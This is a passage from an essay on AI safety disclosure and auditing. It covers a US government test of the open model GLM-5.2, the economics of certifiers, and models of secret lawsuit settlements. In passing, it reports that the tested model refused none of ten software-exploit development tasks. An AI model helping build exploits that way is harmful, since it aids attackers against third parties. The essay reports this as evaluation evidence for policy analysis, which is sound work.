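Governments have mostly not acted on adverse findings. The study found that 40 of 211 had some uptake in policy, and only one case involved binding action. If a developer can receive an adverse finding without losing customers or permission to operate, it has little reason to seek a better one.

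### Tests that need no permission

CAISI, the US government's testing center, did not need Z.ai's cooperation to test GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the center downloaded the model's files from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. Any reluctance Z.ai had to disclose results therefore could not affect whether they were published.

Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI's findings on all three were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. But it answered them less often than other Chinese models, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

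A skeptical reader applying the unraveling argument would have assumed the worst about each missing result. That would have been wrong for hijacking at least, where Z.ai's model would have compared well with other open models. Z.ai may not have run the test, or may not have thought that customers cared about the result.

CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's capability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software-engineering test that CAISI had created and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. A private test is harder to train for, but other researchers cannot repeat it.

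Government testing without a developer's permission has limits. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, especially on security. Anyone can test the public version of a closed model, but CAISI measured the full capabilities of American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot obtain. A developer's confidentiality cost still matters for tests that require such access. Testing without permission therefore works best for separating developers of open models, including the Chinese companies that publish least.

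### Certifiers and their customers

Lawmakers have considered making every large developer hire an auditor. The version of the RAISE Act that New York enacted in December 2025 required an annual independent audit and a published summary with redactions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature later repealed that version and replaced it with the present one. California lawmakers also dropped a plan for audits from 2030, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. The idea has since returned in a California proposal called the Assure Act, described in Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

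How much readers learn from an audit depends on what the auditor has a reason to reveal. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analyzed a certifier that can learn a seller's quality perfectly, sets its own fee and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. He found that a certifier without competitors may reveal almost nothing.

The example with scores from 0 to 100 shows why. Suppose the certifier promises to publish exact scores. Its most profitable fee is 25, which only developers above 50 pay, so it earns an average of 12.5 for each developer in the industry. Now suppose it issues the same certificate to everyone who pays, and readers assume that a developer without one has a score of 0. Certified developers are valued at the average score, 50, so the certifier can charge almost 50 and every developer will pay. It earns almost four times as much as it would by publishing exact scores,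 and readers learn nothing about how the developers differ.

Developers buy this empty certificate only because going without it would look terrible. Strong developers would prefer a certifier that published their scores, so competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, as Lizzeri found. If the worst products are so harmful that buyers would pay to avoid them, a certifier has to exclude some sellers, but it may reveal only that a product has met a minimum standard.

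Unlike Lizzeri's certifier, AI evaluators have competitors, and the government institutes among them do not depend on fees. But Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, and an evaluator that hopes for further work may hesitate to publish a ranking that puts its client last. An audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework would also resemble the empty certificate, because a company with weak rules and one with strict rules could both pass.

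Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She proposes that outside evaluators instead investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluator too, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. In terms of the models, readers would examine the evidence themselves instead of taking an evaluator's verdict on trust.

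Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which fell below California's reporting threshold. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra accepts that such reports won't be completely transparent, because staff are limited and companies' intellectual property needs protection.

Another benefit Cotra sees is that companies could learn enough about each other's safety work to copy it. But details that let a rival reproduce a safety technique may also reveal how the developer trains its models, and a company that expects this will ask for more redactions. Cotra says that private exchanges between companies have proved very difficult in practice. Even if they worked, they would not show the public which developers were strong, and in Ding's model a confidential channel can replace public warnings altogether.

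### Lawsuits and secret settlements

A customer who sues can reveal a poor safety record even if the company published nothing. The company may therefore pay to settle on condition that the customer keeps quiet. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Secrecy and Safety*, model how such settlements affect the products a firm sells.

The firm buys a technology before it knows how safe the technology is. It sells a first batch of products, learns about their safety from injured customers, and then decides whether to replace the technology. If settlements are secret, injured customers cannot pool their evidence, so fewer can prove what harmed them. The firm replaces its technology if the probability that a customer uses the product without injury is below:

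average safety of a new technology − replacement cost per customer / combined loss per injury

The combined loss is the cost of the injury plus both sides' expected settlement costs. For example, suppose safety is spread evenly between 80% and 100%, and replacing a technology costs 5.5 per customer. An injury costs the customer 100, and each settlement costs the two sides 50 in total to negotiate. If 20% of injured customers can prove their cases under secrecy and 80% can under openness, the combined loss is 110 under secrecy and 140 under openness. The firm replaces any technology that is less than 85% safe under secrecy, or less than 86.1% safe under openness.

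The difference is small because customers who expect little compensation will pay less for the product, so the firm pays for injuries even when it escapes lawsuits. Secrecy affects the decision only by saving settlement costs, so the firm keeps a few technologies that it would otherwise replace.

Secrecy lowers average safety in a second way, even if it does not weaken lawsuits. Later customers do not know the firm's record, so a firm with a safe product has to signal its safety through a high price, which makes customers buy less often. Suppose the product is worth 200 to a customer, and a perfectly safe technology could earn 60 per unit in another use, with less safe ones earning proportionately less. The paper's formula then implies that about 91% of customers buy a perfectly safe product, while all of them buy the least safe product the firm would keep.

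Those lost sales give the firm a reason to commit to openness. If secrecy does not weaken lawsuits, the firm will always pay some amount for an auditor who can prove that it hides no settlements, and it chooses openness if the auditor charges less than that amount. The firm will pay less as secrecy weakens lawsuits more, and it may then prefer secrecy even if auditing is free.

The firm chooses between openness and secrecy before it knows its safety record, so choosing openness does not depend on having good news. AI developers could do something similar by promising, before they train a model, to publish every result from an agreed set of tests and letting an auditor check that they did. A weak developer would be much less willing to make that promise after seeing the results.

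In this model, safe and unsafe products can sell at the same price (pooling) when the firm bears a large share of the losses. A firm with a safer product expects fewer claims, so each lost sale costs it more, and it becomes less willing to give up sales by charging a high price. In the example, if the two sides also share their legal costs equally, pooling occurs once more than 48% of injured customers can prove their cases under secrecy. Heavier liability can therefore make it harder for customers to tell products apart, even though it compensates more injured customers.

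How much liability a firm bears also affects whether requiring disclosure is worthwhile. Daughety and Reinganum's model of disclosure and price signaling shows that a safe firm with little liability sometimes signals its safety with a high price when publishing would be better for society, so a disclosure law may help. When heavy liability leads a safe firm to signal with a low price instead, disclosure would let it raise that price, which makes society worse off even if disclosure is free. This argument against disclosure is weak for AI because it applies only where prices already reveal safety.

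If injured customers could always recover their full losses, they would have no reason to care which developer was weak. Polinsky and Shavell's model of strict liability assumes full recovery, and firms in it have no reason to disclose. Pooling would still occur but would not hurt customers. Full compensation is implausible for the disasters that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, which could kill many people or cost more than a developer is worth. The RAISE Act also gives victims no new right to sue, and according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, only New York's attorney general can enforce it.
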